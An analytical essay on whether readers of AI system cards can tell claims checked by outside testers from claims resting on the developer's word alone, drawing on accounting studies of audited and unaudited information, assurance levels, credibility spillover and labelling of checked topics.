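# Whether readers tell verified from unverified claims in AI system documentation

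## What a system card contains and what it means for a claim to be verified

A system card is a document that an AI company publishes with a new model, describing what the model can do, how staff tested it, what risks they see and what safeguards they have built. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all release such documents, some under the older name of model card. Some of the results may come from outsiders, such as a government institute or a security firm that had access to the model. Other statements rest on the company's word alone. A reader who trusts the outsiders may come to trust those statements too. Saying when that has happened, and when it is a mistake, requires a few definitions.

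### Where system cards came from and who reads them

The genre began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. The paper included two examples, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. A card would give the model's intended uses, the data behind its scores and its accuracy for different groups of people, such as by age or skin type. It would also name the developer, partly so that readers could allow for conflicts of interest. The paper's list of suggested entries doesn't include who ran the tests, presumably because the answer seemed obvious.

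Meta introduced the system card four years later. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues wanted to document how the components of a product fit together (*System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, 2022). Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the reason that models seldom work alone. The same image classifier, for example, might flag harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. Meta's pilot card covered the ranking of the Instagram feed. In 2023 OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* applied the idea to a large language model. OpenAI credited both earlier formats and wrote about use policies and abuse monitoring as well as the model.

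System cards have since grown much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026) counts six pages of assessment in the card for Claude 3.5, from June 2024, and more than 200 in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentator who reads the card for each new frontier model puts the card for those two models at 319 pages and admits to skipping parts of it.

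Mitchell and colleagues intended their cards for many readers, including engineers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model and people affected by its output. Meta hoped that both experts and nonexperts would understand its cards. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, that long cards were very important but were not serving users or affected communities (*AI System Disclosures*, 2024).

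Because cards have no common layout, where a statement appears is a poor guide to who vouches for it. The NTIA staff found that developers often describe their cards as following the 2018 proposal, but that the contents vary widely. Meta broke down LLaMA's training data by source, but for LLaMA 2 it said only that it had used a new mix of publicly available data. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, with usage information alone under 97 labels.

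System cards contain several kinds of claims. Some are measurements, such as benchmark scores. Anthropic (2026), for example, reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% on a test of political even-handedness that the company uses on its own models and that another Claude model grades. Some claims describe safeguards, such as automated filters that block help with chemical weapons. Others are judgements about risk, such as Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from unintended behaviour by Sonnet 5.5 is low. System cards also include results from outside testers. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and OpenAI reported the conclusion as "probably not yet".

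Mixed cases are common enough to confuse readers. In its summary for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic gives a score on a security benchmark and names the company and two government bodies that built the benchmark, but doesn't say who ran it. A reader could easily assume from those names that the builders had checked the score.

### One score and four ways to stand behind it

A claim in a system card is verified when someone other than the developer has checked it and readers can see who checked it and how. A developer claim may well be true, but it rests on the developer's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, also distinguishes verification, which means confirming a specific claim, from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing a model or the organisation that runs it. An outsider can do either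 one without the other.

Take an invented case. A developer reports that its new model refused 92% of 500 requests for help with dangerous chemistry.

If only the developer was involved in a test, the reader has to trust that the test took place, that it used the model customers get, that staff graded the answers fairly, and that they didn't run it several times and report only the best result.

Suppose an outsider reruns the test with the same 500 requests and also gets 91%. That rules out fabrication, arithmetic errors and most lucky runs, but it doesn't show that the test was well designed. If the 500 requests are so crude that no competent poisoner would type them, the rerun has the same flaw. The outsider may also have received a different version of the model from the one on sale. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors who reproduce a company's evaluations to confirm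 that the audited model matches the deployed one.

An outsider might instead write its own requests, with rewordings and long conversations that approach the subject indirectly, and find that the model refuses 70% of them. This is better evidence of whether the model will help a poisoner, which is what the reader cares about. It bears on the conclusion the developer draws from the 92% score, but it does not check the score itself, and both numbers can be right. A reader who sees "external testing" near the 92% may think the outsider checked that figure.

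Finally, an outsider may review the developer's reasoning and judge whether the 92%, along with other evidence, supports the conclusion that the risk is low. Even a demanding review, with access to confidential documents, may not include any tests. In that case the reviewer can endorse the conclusion, but the 92% remains a developer claim.

Any of the three is better than the developer's word alone, but which is best depends on the claim. The rerun is the best of the three for checking a number and close to useless for checking what the number means. Accountants make a similar distinction. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international rules for this kind of work, defines two types of engagement. In an attestation engagement, somebody else does the measuring and the practitioner (the independent checker)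 gives a conclusion on the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two outsiders can do the same kind of check with very different amounts of effort. Accountants describe this difference using two standard levels of assurance. Assurance is an independent checker's stated conclusion about whether given information is correct. The IAASB defines both levels by "engagement risk", the risk that the checker gives the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material misstatement (roughly, an error big enough to matter to its users).

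For *reasonable assurance*, the checker reduces that risk to an acceptably low level and then states a positive opinion that the company has presented the information fairly. For *limited assurance*, the checker does less work, accepts a higher risk, and states a negative conclusion that nothing has come to the checker's attention to make them believe the information is materially wrong.

The negative wording conveys less assurance than the positive opinion. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025), which explains the board's standard for sustainability reports, describes limited assurance as a wide range, from just enough to raise users' confidence by an amount "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. A checker giving limited assurance must investigate further only if the planned procedures turn up something suspicious. Even reasonable assurance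 falls short of certainty, because checkers test samples and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

For the chemistry score, limited assurance might mean that a checker interviews the staff who ran the test, regrades 50 of the 500 answers and finds no problems. Reasonable assurance might mean that a checker runs the whole test again on the released model, traces every answer that staff left out of the count, and states that 92% is a fair figure. In either case, the developer could truthfully write in the system card that the checker "reviewed" the result.

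Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "limited assurance" for the lowest of their four AI audit levels, at which a small team spends a few weeks on one system and takes the company's statements largely at face value. They concede that this would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Their sample conclusion for this level has the familiar negative form: after three weeks of testing, the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

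IAASB allows a checker to give reasonable assurance on some topics in a report and limited assurance on others, and stresses that users need to understand which is which. Accountants call the rest of the document, which has no assurance, "other information". The assurance boundary is the line between what the checker covered and this other information. IAASB notes in its definitions that a serious factual error in the other information may undermine the credibility of the whole document. With system cards, the worry is instead that sound checking of some claims lends credibility to the unchecked ones.

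### Misclassification and credibility spillover

That worry covers two different things, and experimenters have to measure them differently.

Misclassification is a reader's belief that an outsider checked a statement when no outsider did. Because this is a factual error, an experimenter can measure it by asking readers. They read the card, then mark which statements on a list the outside tester checked. The error rate is the share of unchecked statements that they mark as checked. A "don't know" option helps, because a reader who guesses between "yes" and "no" will get half the answers wrong. The experimenter should also count checked statements marked as unchecked, because a reader who marks everything as unchecked will score perfectly on the unchecked statements without having understood anything. If readers cannot look back at the card, their errors may come from poor memory instead of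 poor understanding.

Credibility spillover is a rise in belief in an unchecked claim because someone checked other claims. Asking readers how much they believe an unchecked claim isn't enough to measure it, because a reader who rates the claim eight out of ten may simply find it plausible. The experimenter needs two versions of the card, identical except that one shows that an outsider checked some of the claims, and assigns readers to a version at random. Both groups rate a claim that nobody checked in either version. If the average is 6.0 in the group that saw checks elsewhere and 5.0 in the group that saw none, the spillover is one point. The difference can also be negative if readers wonder why the tester left that claim unchecked.

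Spillover and misclassification can each occur without the other. Spillover occurs alone when a reader knows that no outsider examined the developer's description of its filters, but believes it more anyway because a company willing to let testers in is probably well run. Another reader may wrongly believe that the testers examined the filters, but trust testers too little to find the description any more credible.

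Labelling a claim "not externally checked" can correct readers who thought it had been checked, but it gives no new information to those who already knew it hadn't. To measure how much spillover would remain with good labelling, an experimenter can add a third version of the card, with the same checks and a clear mark on every statement showing whether it was checked. Looking only at readers who classified every statement correctly is a weaker method, because they are probably more careful than other readers in other ways too.

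### When spillover is rational

Misclassification is always a mistake. Spillover may not be, and a little arithmetic shows why.

Suppose that half of all developers are careful and half are careless. Of the claims that a careful developer makes, 95% are true; of a careless developer's claims, 60% are. A reader who cannot tell which kind of developer wrote a card should give a random claim in it a probability of

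0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775

or 77.5%. Now an outsider picks three claims at random, checks them, and all three hold. For a careful developer the chance of that was 0.95³, about 0.857. For a careless one it was 0.60³, or 0.216. Since the two kinds of developer were equally likely to begin with, the probability that this one is careful is now

0.857 / (0.857 + 0.216) ≈ 0.80

and the probability that the next, unchecked claim is true is

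0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60 ≈ 0.88.

The reader's belief in a claim that nobody has examined should rise by about ten percentage points, because the three checks were evidence about the developer, who also wrote the fourth claim. If the outsider had instead checked a single random claim and found it false, the reader's belief in the next one should have dropped to about 64%.

The result is different if the developer, not the outsider, picks the three claims and chooses ones it knows will pass. A careless developer can do this as easily as a careful one, because a long card contains plenty of true claims even if only 60% of them are true. All three claims would pass with either kind of developer, so the passes don't show which kind it is. The odds that the developer is careful stay even, and the probability that the next claim is true stays at 77.5%.

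On a short card, when a developer chooses true claims for a tester to check, the remaining claims are slightly less likely to be true than the full set. For example, a card might make 20 claims, of which 19 are true if the developer is careful and 12 if it is careless. If the developer has three true claims tested, 16 of the remaining 17 are true in the first case and 9 in the second. The average share of true claims falls from 77.5% to about 74%.

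In both cases, the reader sees three claims that passed their checks, so it is a mistake to move to 88% without asking who chose the claims. Choosing after the checks is just as misleading, since a developer that commissions ten checks and publishes only the three that passed has also guaranteed three passes. A reader who doesn't know how the claims were selected, and considers a random draw and a rigged one equally likely, should arrive at about 81%.

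All this assumes that careless developers are as willing as careful ones to bring in testers. If half of the careless developers refuse while every careful one agrees, a tester's presence alone raises the probability for a random claim to 83%, before any results come in. That might be a decent reason to expect some spillover in practice, but it weakens as outside testing becomes routine, and real selection is rarely random. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information. They expect an audit to catch cherry-picked results only at their second level and above, where auditors work for months and rely mainly on evidence they have gathered directly.

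An experiment in which readers' belief in an unchecked claim rises does not by itself show that they made an error. Whether they did depends on what they knew, or could have found out, about who picked the claims for checking.

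## Annual reports that mix audited and unaudited information

Company annual reports resemble system cards more than any other document researchers have tested on readers. An outside accounting firm audits the financial statements (the balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and their notes) and gives reasonable assurance on them. The company adds its own text, such as a letter from the chief executive and a discussion of the year's results, on which the auditor gives no assurance. Readers get both from the company, often in the same document.

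### The shareholder letter and the hyperlink

In the 1990s companies began putting their reports on the web, where a reader can move from an audited page to an unaudited one with a click. In 2000 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting rules, warned that a company might give visitors the impression that other sites it linked to were as accurate and reliable as its own (quoted in Kelton, 2006, *Internet Financial Reporting*).

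In an experiment published in 2001, Frank Hodge asked MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, to assess a company's earnings potential. They received its audited financial statements and an optimistic, unaudited letter from management to shareholders. Some read both on paper, and others read them on a website that hyperlinked the letter to the statements. Hodge measured how much of the unaudited information they took for audited, how credible they found it, and what they thought the company could earn.

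The students with hyperlinks had a misclassification rate of 37%, compared with 22% for those with paper, according to figures that Kelton reports. The hyperlink group also found the unaudited information more credible. When Hodge added a label reading "AUDITED/NOT AUDITED", both effects shrank but did not disappear. He concluded that companies can influence readers by hyperlinking, and that a simple disclosure rule would reduce that influence.

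The students who had the letter on paper, physically separate from the accounts, still got 22% of it wrong. Hyperlinks made this error worse, and most later writers cite only that effect, but the 22% deserves as much attention. Kelton remarks in a footnote that both groups seem to have blended audited and unaudited information.

The seriousness of a 22% error rate depends on how many students were guessing. Guesses are wrong half the time, so 22% would mean that 44% of the answers were guesses if all the others were correct. On the same assumption, 37% would mean that about three quarters were guesses. Fewer students were guessing if some firmly believed, wrongly, that auditors check such letters. A reader who is guessing may only need a reminder, while one with a firm false belief has to be persuaded that it is wrong.

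Hyperlinks affected students' judgements of the company less than they affected the letter's credibility. Students who found the letter more credible also expected higher earnings, which suggests that hyperlinks made the letter more credible and that this made students more optimistic. But Kelton describes the difference in expected earnings between the hyperlink and paper groups as "marginal at best". The causation could also run the other way, because a student who already likes a company will probably find its management more believable.

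Hodge's experiment also does not cleanly measure credibility spillover, because every student had audited accounts. The comparison shows the effect of placing the letter closer to those accounts. Since the label reduced both the misclassification and the extra credibility, some of the extra credibility probably came from students who thought the auditor had checked the letter.

### A second experiment with a different answer

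Kelton ran a similar test on 59 first-year MBA students. The accounts came from a real company, under a false name, in the year before it filed for bankruptcy, so the correct answer was that the company was in poor condition. Twenty-nine students also received a cheerful, unaudited letter from management, from which Kelton had removed everything that a panel of experts thought relevant. Kelton used three formats: paper, a website with hyperlinks, and a set of screens without hyperlinks. Kelton included the third because Hodge's design could not separate the effect of hyperlinks from the effect of reading on a screen.

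The students put the materials away, did some arithmetic to clear their short-term memory, and then answered questions, including whether the letter was audited. Kelton gives the share of correct answers as 82% in one place and 85% in another, so about one student in six was wrong. The format made no significant difference. The students who got the answer wrong did not judge the company differently from those who got it right.

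The study was far too small for its null results to count as a failure to replicate Hodge. With about ten students per format, a comparison of two formats would detect a real gap between 37% and 22% only about one time in ten. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require around 140 readers per format. Kelton wanted at least 120 participants in total and says low statistical power may explain the null results. The overall error rate is also imprecise, since five wrong answers out of 29 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in twenty to one in three.

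The studies may also differ in real ways. Kelton suggests that the websites had different designs and that students in 2006 were more used to the web. Hyperlinks can help in some uses. In a later experiment with 100 retail investors, summarised in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, links between a company's risk disclosures and the related lines in its accounts helped readers use the disclosures. Such links take readers from a claim to the relevant numbers, which is different from putting an upbeat letter one click away from an audit.

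In Kelton's dissertation, students who received the letter took a milder view of the failing company than students who saw only the accounts, even though they rated the letter poorly. On average they gave it 2.9 out of 7 for objectivity and 2.3 for relevance, and said that it accounted for about a tenth of their judgement. The average difference on future earnings was 1.3 points among paper readers and 0.8 among hyperlink readers. The groups had between eight and eleven members, so this may be chance. If the effect is real, an "unaudited" label would not prevent it, because most of these readers already knew that the letter was unaudited.

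### What investors believe the auditor covers

Both experiments used students and a single company. In *Another Piece Of The "Expectations Gap"*, Bedard, Sutton and colleagues (2012) instead surveyed professional and nonprofessional investors about which information auditors cover, both on company websites and in the components of the 10-K, the annual report that companies listed in the US file with the regulator. Accountants use "expectations gap" to mean the difference between the assurance auditors think they give and the assurance users think they get.

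Professional investors were more likely than nonprofessionals to identify the audited components correctly, but many in both groups wrongly believed that auditors had covered information outside the financial statements. Layout and memory are unlikely to explain this error, because a survey of this kind measures the assumptions investors hold before they open a particular report.

Bedard and colleagues also found some evidence that investors used certain categories of information more often when they thought an auditor had checked them. A survey can't show whether the belief led to the use. Investors may rely on a section because they think it was audited, or they may assume that such a useful section must have been audited. Either way, the investors who think a section was audited are the most exposed to errors in it.

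A more recent survey of institutional investors by the Center for Audit Quality, an industry body for auditors, found that 90% placed a high degree of trust in audited financial statements (CAQ, 2025). When asked what they used most often in making investment decisions, 75% named independent audits, 74% annual reports and 74% sustainability reports. Yet another CAQ paper explains that the auditor of a company's accounts has no responsibility for sustainability figures published separately from those accounts, and only a small percentage of companies hire auditors to check any of those figures. The survey doesn't prove that investors confuse audited and unaudited information, since they can read an unaudited report and discount it, but using both equally often gives them many chances to forget which was audited.

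### What auditors do with "other information"

There is a complication that a question like "was the letter audited?" hides. Auditors do usually read the letter.

ISA 720, the international standard on the subject, requires an auditor to read the other information in an annual report and consider whether it conflicts with the financial statements or with what the auditor learned during the audit. If the chief executive's letter says sales rose by 20% but the accounts show a rise of 12%, the auditor has to raise this with the company and, if the company won't correct it, address it in the audit report. The letter might also say that customers love the new product and that the next factory will open in the spring. Nothing in the accounts contradicts either claim, and the auditor has no duty to call customers or visit the building site, so both claims can appear in the report without the auditor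 having checked whether they are supported.

The auditor's report then includes a paragraph on the other information. In it, the auditor states that the audit opinion does not cover this material, that the auditor gives no assurance on it, and usually that there is nothing to report. A reader is therefore right to think that the auditor "looked at" the letter, but wrong to think that the auditor vouched for it. An experimenter who offers only "audited" and "unaudited" as answers can't distinguish these two beliefs, so some of the errors in such studies may be less serious than they appear.

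Few readers will learn the distinction from the paragraph itself. Although Kelton told the students to read everything, only 46% said they had read the auditor's report, while 95% said they had read the balance sheet.

US audit reports have contained less on the subject. As of 2013, the US standard required auditors to read and consider the other information. That year the PCAOB, which regulates US auditors, proposed that they also evaluate it for factual errors, and that they state in the audit report their responsibility for it and the results of that evaluation. FM magazine's *US standard-setter proposes sweeping changes to the auditor’s reporting model* reports that Martin Baumann, the board's chief auditor, called this an incremental change because it would add specific procedures. The board left this proposal out when it adopted a new form of audit report in 2017.

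The web made the boundary harder to draw, because it was unclear where the "document" containing the accounts ended. *Audit Issues and Content Analysis of Audit Practices* (Fisher, Oyelere and Laswad, 2002) compares how different countries answered this question. Under US guidance at the time, auditors did not have to read other information on a website, even when the audited accounts were on the same site. New Zealand's standard applied to any document containing an audited report, which arguably included websites.

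Australian guidance recommended that auditors name the audited statements in an audit report on the web and state that they gave no opinion on anything hyperlinked to or from those statements. The British guidance suggested that they also identify the other information they had read for consistency. The British design seems better because readers can tell what the auditors audited, what they only read, and what they didn't check at all.

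Others wanted to mark the boundary on the page. Fisher and colleagues collect suggestions for borders, watermarks, warning pages between the audited and unaudited parts of a site, and digital signatures over the audited part. Only one proposal, keeping the audited pages on the auditor's own website, would take control of the display away from the company. In a 1999 survey of the 100 largest US companies, 22% of the online audit reports contained hyperlinks, which the companies must have added because the auditors had delivered the reports without them.

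Companies could also leave the audit report off their websites. A 1998 British survey described by Fisher and colleagues found that 15% of companies with detailed accounts online omitted the audit report and didn't indicate whether the figures had been audited. The proportion was 92% for pages of "financial highlights". In a US study, companies whose auditors had raised doubts about their survival were more likely than others to omit the report. Readers of company websites therefore see the favourable reports and miss many of the others, which is the same kind of selection as publishing only the checks that passed.

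In *Investigating investors' reactions to the consistency check paragraph in the auditor's report*, Harding, Hoang and Khan tested whether the paragraph on other information helps those who do read it. They recruited 336 nonprofessional investors online and showed them a company's non-financial information, either integrated with the financial information or separate from it. The audit report came in four versions. One had no paragraph about consistency, one had the standard ISA 720 wording, and one had wording from the Dutch version of the standard, which gives a more positive, "reasonable"-level conclusion that the information is consistent. In the fourth, an auditor had given assurance on the non-financial information itself.

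Investors who saw the standard wording found the non-financial information about as reliable as investors who saw no paragraph at all. Investors who saw the Dutch wording found it as reliable as when an auditor had given assurance on it. Harding and colleagues take this as a reason to adopt the Dutch wording, since it makes the paragraph more useful to investors.

However, checking that a statement is consistent with the accounts takes much less work than checking that it is true, and a reader who understood this should trust the second check more. These investors apparently gave both the same credit. If so, the stronger wording made the paragraph more persuasive without helping readers tell what the auditor had done. Readers may ignore the standard wording, but it did not lead them to trust the information too much.

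This is an interim result, and the effect of the wording on reliability was only marginally significant. Each of the eight combinations of layout and audit report had about 42 investors, so "as reliable as" means that the experiment found no difference between fairly small groups. Harding and colleagues were planning a follow-up with a larger sample. They also found that the Dutch wording and the assurance made the non-financial information more important to investors mainly when it was separate from the financial information. One possible explanation is that integrated information already gains credibility from the audited figures around it, as the hyperlinked letter seemed to, so a further check would add less. The experiment didn't test this directly.

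### Adjusted earnings, with and without an audit

Many companies publish a second set of profit figures that they define themselves. Accountants call these non-GAAP measures because they depart from generally accepted accounting principles, the rules that govern the audited statements. A company might report "adjusted earnings" that leave out the cost of closing a factory, on the grounds that it won't close another next year. Auditors don't currently audit these measures, and the rules give companies a lot of freedom in defining them.

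Annual reports offer a chance to look for credibility spillover in real markets. NUGSB Insights, from the business school of Nazarbayev University in Kazakhstan, describes a study of companies that announced material restatements, which are admissions of serious errors in their official accounts. Afterwards, the market's reaction to the non-GAAP earnings that these companies reported voluntarily fell by about 40%. The study's interpretation is that credibility spills over from the mandatory figures to the voluntary ones, so investors who lose faith in the mandatory figures also discount the voluntary ones.

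A restatement, like a failed check on one claim in a system card, is a sound reason to believe the company's other claims less. But companies usually calculate adjusted earnings by adding or subtracting items from official earnings, so an error in official earnings carries over into the adjusted figure. Some of the 40% drop may reflect this arithmetic rather than a general loss of trust. The study also concerns credibility that investors withdrew after a failure, so one can't assume that a clean audit raises belief in the other figures by a similar amount.

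In *Auditing Non-GAAP Measures*, Anderson, Hobson and Sommerfeldt (2021) tested whether it would help to audit the adjusted figures too, before any regulator had required it. They gave participants acting as investors a non-GAAP measure that was either informative, and so should have been used in judging the company, or uninformative, and so should have been ignored. Some participants received an audited measure and others an unaudited one.

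Participants used the informative measure whether or not it was audited. They correctly ignored the uninformative measure when it was unaudited, but used it when it was audited. Further analysis was consistent with the explanation Anderson and colleagues had predicted, that investors take an audited measure to be useful.

This is a mistake because an auditor can confirm that a figure is accurate without showing that it is useful. Suppose a chain of coffee shops reports a profit figure that leaves out what it spends on coffee. An auditor can confirm that the company calculated the figure correctly, but the figure still doesn't show whether the company makes money. The participants seem to have substituted an easier question (did somebody check this measure?) for a hard one (is it useful?), which psychologists call "attribute substitution".

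This is neither misclassification nor credibility spillover. The participants knew what the auditor had checked and misunderstood what the check was for.

One could defend them by arguing that an audit is some evidence that a number is useful, since audits cost money and a company might not pay to audit a worthless number. I doubt that this defense works.

The participants with the unaudited version worked out that the measure was uninformative, so the materials contained enough information for any participant to do so. The defence is even weaker outside the laboratory, because a company that can choose which measures to have audited has an incentive to choose flattering ones.

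The result is also a problem for the remedy that worked in Hodge's experiment. An "audited" label on the coffee chain's figure would be true, but it would draw attention to the same fact that misled Anderson and colleagues' participants. A system card could mislead readers in the same way if it marks a benchmark score as externally reproduced when the benchmark measures little of what they want to know.

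## Sustainability reports in which only some topics are checked

Auditors must by law cover certain parts of an annual report, but an AI company that invites outside testers chooses what they test. In that respect, a system card is closer to a sustainability report, in which a company describes its carbon emissions, treatment of workers and similar matters. In the United States and many other countries, companies choose whether to have such a report checked, which topics the checker will cover and how thoroughly.

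### Choosing what to have checked

Baier, Göttsche and colleagues explain in *Too Good To Be True* (2021) that the company and the checker negotiate which topics are checked. The main standards recommend, but don't require, covering the topics that matter most to readers, and a company may prefer topics on which it does exceptionally well. No common standard tells the company how to mark which parts of the report were checked. An AI company makes a similar choice of topics when it hires a security firm to test its model's hacking skills but nobody to test its claims about bias. The choice matters because checks on hand-picked claims reveal little about the others.

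Gürtürk and Hahn (2016), whose count Baier and colleagues cite, read 61 assurance statements and found that 87% left out parts of the sustainability report. Only 13% used symbols to show which information the checker had covered. The two figures measure different things and add up to 100 by coincidence. Earlier counts found symbols at 10% of companies between 2002 and 2004, and in 6% of reports from 2006 and 2007. Without symbols, a reader who wants to know whether anyone checked the workplace accident figure has to look for the topic in the assurance statement and remember the answer while reading on. In 2018 Germany's institute of public auditors warned that readers may lose track and mistake unaudited information for audited information.

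*Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of the S&P 500 companies that published a sustainability report for 2023 had at least part of it checked. The vast majority of companies that buy such checks get only limited assurance.

### Green ticks on a clothing company's report

Baier and colleagues studied whether a company can gain credibility by having only unimportant topics checked, and whether clear marking changes this. They recruited master's-level business students at universities in Germany and Australia to stand in for ordinary investors. Of the 220 who began the online questionnaire, 157 finished it, and the analysis covers 150.

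The students read about ABC, a fictional clothing company with more than 3,500 stores, and learned that its two most important topics were emissions and human rights. They then saw a short excerpt from its sustainability report, which described two environmental and two social topics very favorably. Four groups also received an accountant's limited assurance report. The accountant had checked the important topics for two of these groups and only the unimportant ones for the other two. Within each pair, one group saw a green tick beside each checked topic, while the other had to learn from the assurance report which topics were checked. A fifth group, the control, saw no assurance report.

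All the students then rated seven statements on a scale from 1 to 7, for example that the report was accurate or that it was misleading (scored in reverse). The report's credibility score is the average of the seven ratings.

| Topics the accountant checked | How the company showed this | Average credibility | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important | Words only | 4.86 | 28 |
| Important | Green ticks | 4.24 | 31 |
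| Unimportant | Words only | 4.49 | 29 |
| Unimportant | Green ticks | 4.65 | 30 |
| None | No assurance report | 4.50 | 32 |

Together, the four groups with an assurance report averaged 4.55, against 4.50 in the control group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in four.

A company that had only its minor topics checked, and disclosed this in words, scored 4.49, almost the same as a company that had nothing checked. Baier and colleagues conclude that "false signaling", or taking credit for a check that covers little of importance, is unsuccessful as well as unethical. But with about 30 students in a group, the true effect could be nearly half a point in either direction. Even the most successful combination, checking important topics and disclosing this in words, beat the control group by only 0.36 points, which was not clearly distinguishable from chance.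 If checking minor topics raised a company's score by that much, this experiment would probably have missed it.

More surprisingly, ticks on the important topics lowered credibility from 4.86 to 4.24. Baier and colleagues suggest that students took the ticks for an attempt to impress them and marked the report down. They did not measure that suspicion directly, and their explanation fits poorly with the other half of the table. Ticks on the unimportant topics deserved the most suspicion, since they showed that nobody had checked emissions or human rights. Yet students who saw those ticks rated the report 4.65, slightly higher than students who saw none. Perhaps a tick beside a boast about human rights seems defensive in an industry known for scandals, while a tick beside a dull topic doesn't bother anyone, but this would need to be tested.

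Chance could plausibly explain the key statistical result, an interaction in which the effect of the ticks depended on which topics carried them. The interaction was significant after the researchers excluded seven people, two for weak English and five because their ratings were unusually far from their group's average. With those seven included, the pattern kept its direction but was no longer significant. Excluding people who can't follow the text is reasonable. Excluding extreme ratings is harder to justify, because it makes each group look more uniform and so makes the differences between groups look more certain. The study should be repeated before anyone designs a report around this result, since its significance depends on seven people out of 157.

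### What one rating for the whole report can hide

A larger problem here is that the students rated the report as a whole. To measure credibility spillover, an experimenter has to ask about the unchecked topics.

Suppose that ticks raise belief in each of the two checked topics by half a point and lower belief in each of the two unchecked topics by a full point. If readers rate the whole report by averaging the four topics, its rating falls by a quarter of a point. The ticks would then look harmful, even though they had moved belief towards the claims that have support, as a good label should. An overall rating that doesn't change could likewise hide a rise for some topics and a fall for others.

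The experiment also came close to measuring misclassification, because one of the recall questions asked which topics an outsider had checked. But Baier and colleagues report only that 83.3% of the students answered at least two of the recall questions correctly. A student could do that without knowing which topics the accountant had checked, so it remains unclear whether the ticks helped anyone tell the checked topics from the unchecked ones.

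This weakens the researchers' advice that companies should avoid explicit marking. The advice makes sense for a company that wants its report to sound as credible as possible, but a reader wants to believe the report as much as it deserves. Since ABC doesn't exist, there is no way to tell whether 4.24 or 4.86 was closer to the credibility its report deserved. Hodge's label corrected a mistake when it lowered the credibility of an unaudited letter. The ticks may have done the same for ABC's report, which the researchers had deliberately written to be too positive.

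### Unchecked figures beside audited accounts

Some companies publish their sustainability figures and financial accounts in a single integrated report. Auditors always check the accounts, but the sustainability figures may be unchecked. In *Integrated Reporting and Assurance of Sustainability Information*, Reimsbach, Hahn and Gürtürk tested how this affects 104 analysts and fund managers, who had been in the job for almost 12 years on average. More than half of them worked in Germany.

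The investors rated the sustainability performance of Beta, a company modelled on a real one, from 0 to 10. Half received separate financial and sustainability reports, and half received a single report with the same content. In each half, some investors saw sustainability figures that an auditor had checked at the reasonable level, with a notice beside the figures. For the others, the audit covered only the accounts.

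With separate reports, the average rating was 6.90 when an auditor had checked the figures and 4.14 when nobody had, a gap of 2.76 points. In the integrated report, the ratings were 6.96 and 5.71, a gap of 1.25. The gap narrowed because unchecked figures were rated 1.57 points higher when they shared a report with audited accounts, while the rating for checked figures barely changed.

The investors' other two judgements showed the same pattern less clearly. The effect of checking on how heavily they weighed the sustainability information was 1.58 points with separate reports and 1.12 with an integrated one. The effect on Beta's attractiveness as an investment was 1.71 with separate reports and 0.97 with an integrated one. In a standard interaction test, the difference between formats was statistically significant only for the performance rating.

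Reimsbach and colleagues then ran a more sensitive test on all three judgements and found support each time. The test measures how closely the four averages follow a predicted pattern, in which unchecked figures in a separate report are rated lowest, unchecked figures in an integrated report a little higher, and checked figures highest in both formats. But checking alone accounts for most of this pattern. If investors had given every checked version 6.93 and every unchecked version 4.98, regardless of format, the test score would still have been about four fifths of the actual one. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the format mattered, and the case that it did rests on the performance rating.

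### Why the unchecked figures gained

Reimsbach and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which people's overall impression of something influences how they judge its parts. An integrated report always includes an audit statement, so the researchers think investors probably saw the whole document as audited and mistook unchecked sustainability figures for checked ones.

That would be misclassification, but credibility spillover without any misclassification could produce the same numbers. The researchers asked the investors to recall how Beta's carbon emissions had changed and what share of its senior managers were women, but not which figures the auditor had covered. Asking that would have helped to separate the two explanations.

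Other explanations don't involve the audit. A company that puts its emissions figures in its main report may seem to take them more seriously than one that puts them in a separate brochure. Investors who liked Beta's financial results may also have judged the sustainability figures directly below them more favorably. Either effect should also have helped the checked figures, but investors' response to those barely changed. That counts against both explanations but doesn't rule them out, because figures that already had an auditor's support may have had less to gain.

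Selection could also have produced the pattern. Of the 55 investors who received separate reports, 14 never opened the one on sustainability, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. The 41 who chose to read it may have cared more about the subject, known better what a missing check means, and discounted the unchecked figures more. The researchers reached the same conclusions when they included the 14, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

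The simplest explanation may be that investors notice a missing assurance statement more easily than a narrow one. An investor who looks for a statement in a separate, unassured sustainability report finds none, but in the integrated report the investor finds one and has to read it to learn that it covers only the accounts. Many of Kelton's students skipped the auditor's report, and busy fund managers may well have done the same. They would then be misclassifying the unchecked figures through inattention, not because an audit makes everything in a document seem more credible. A simple remedy would be to put a notice beside the unchecked figures.

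The similar pattern that Harding and colleagues found among nonprofessional investors makes it more likely that the format matters, without settling why.

A system card is laid out like the integrated report, but a few weeks of outside testing may not carry the same weight with readers as a financial audit, which investors know is compulsory for listed companies.

### Two levels of checking in one report

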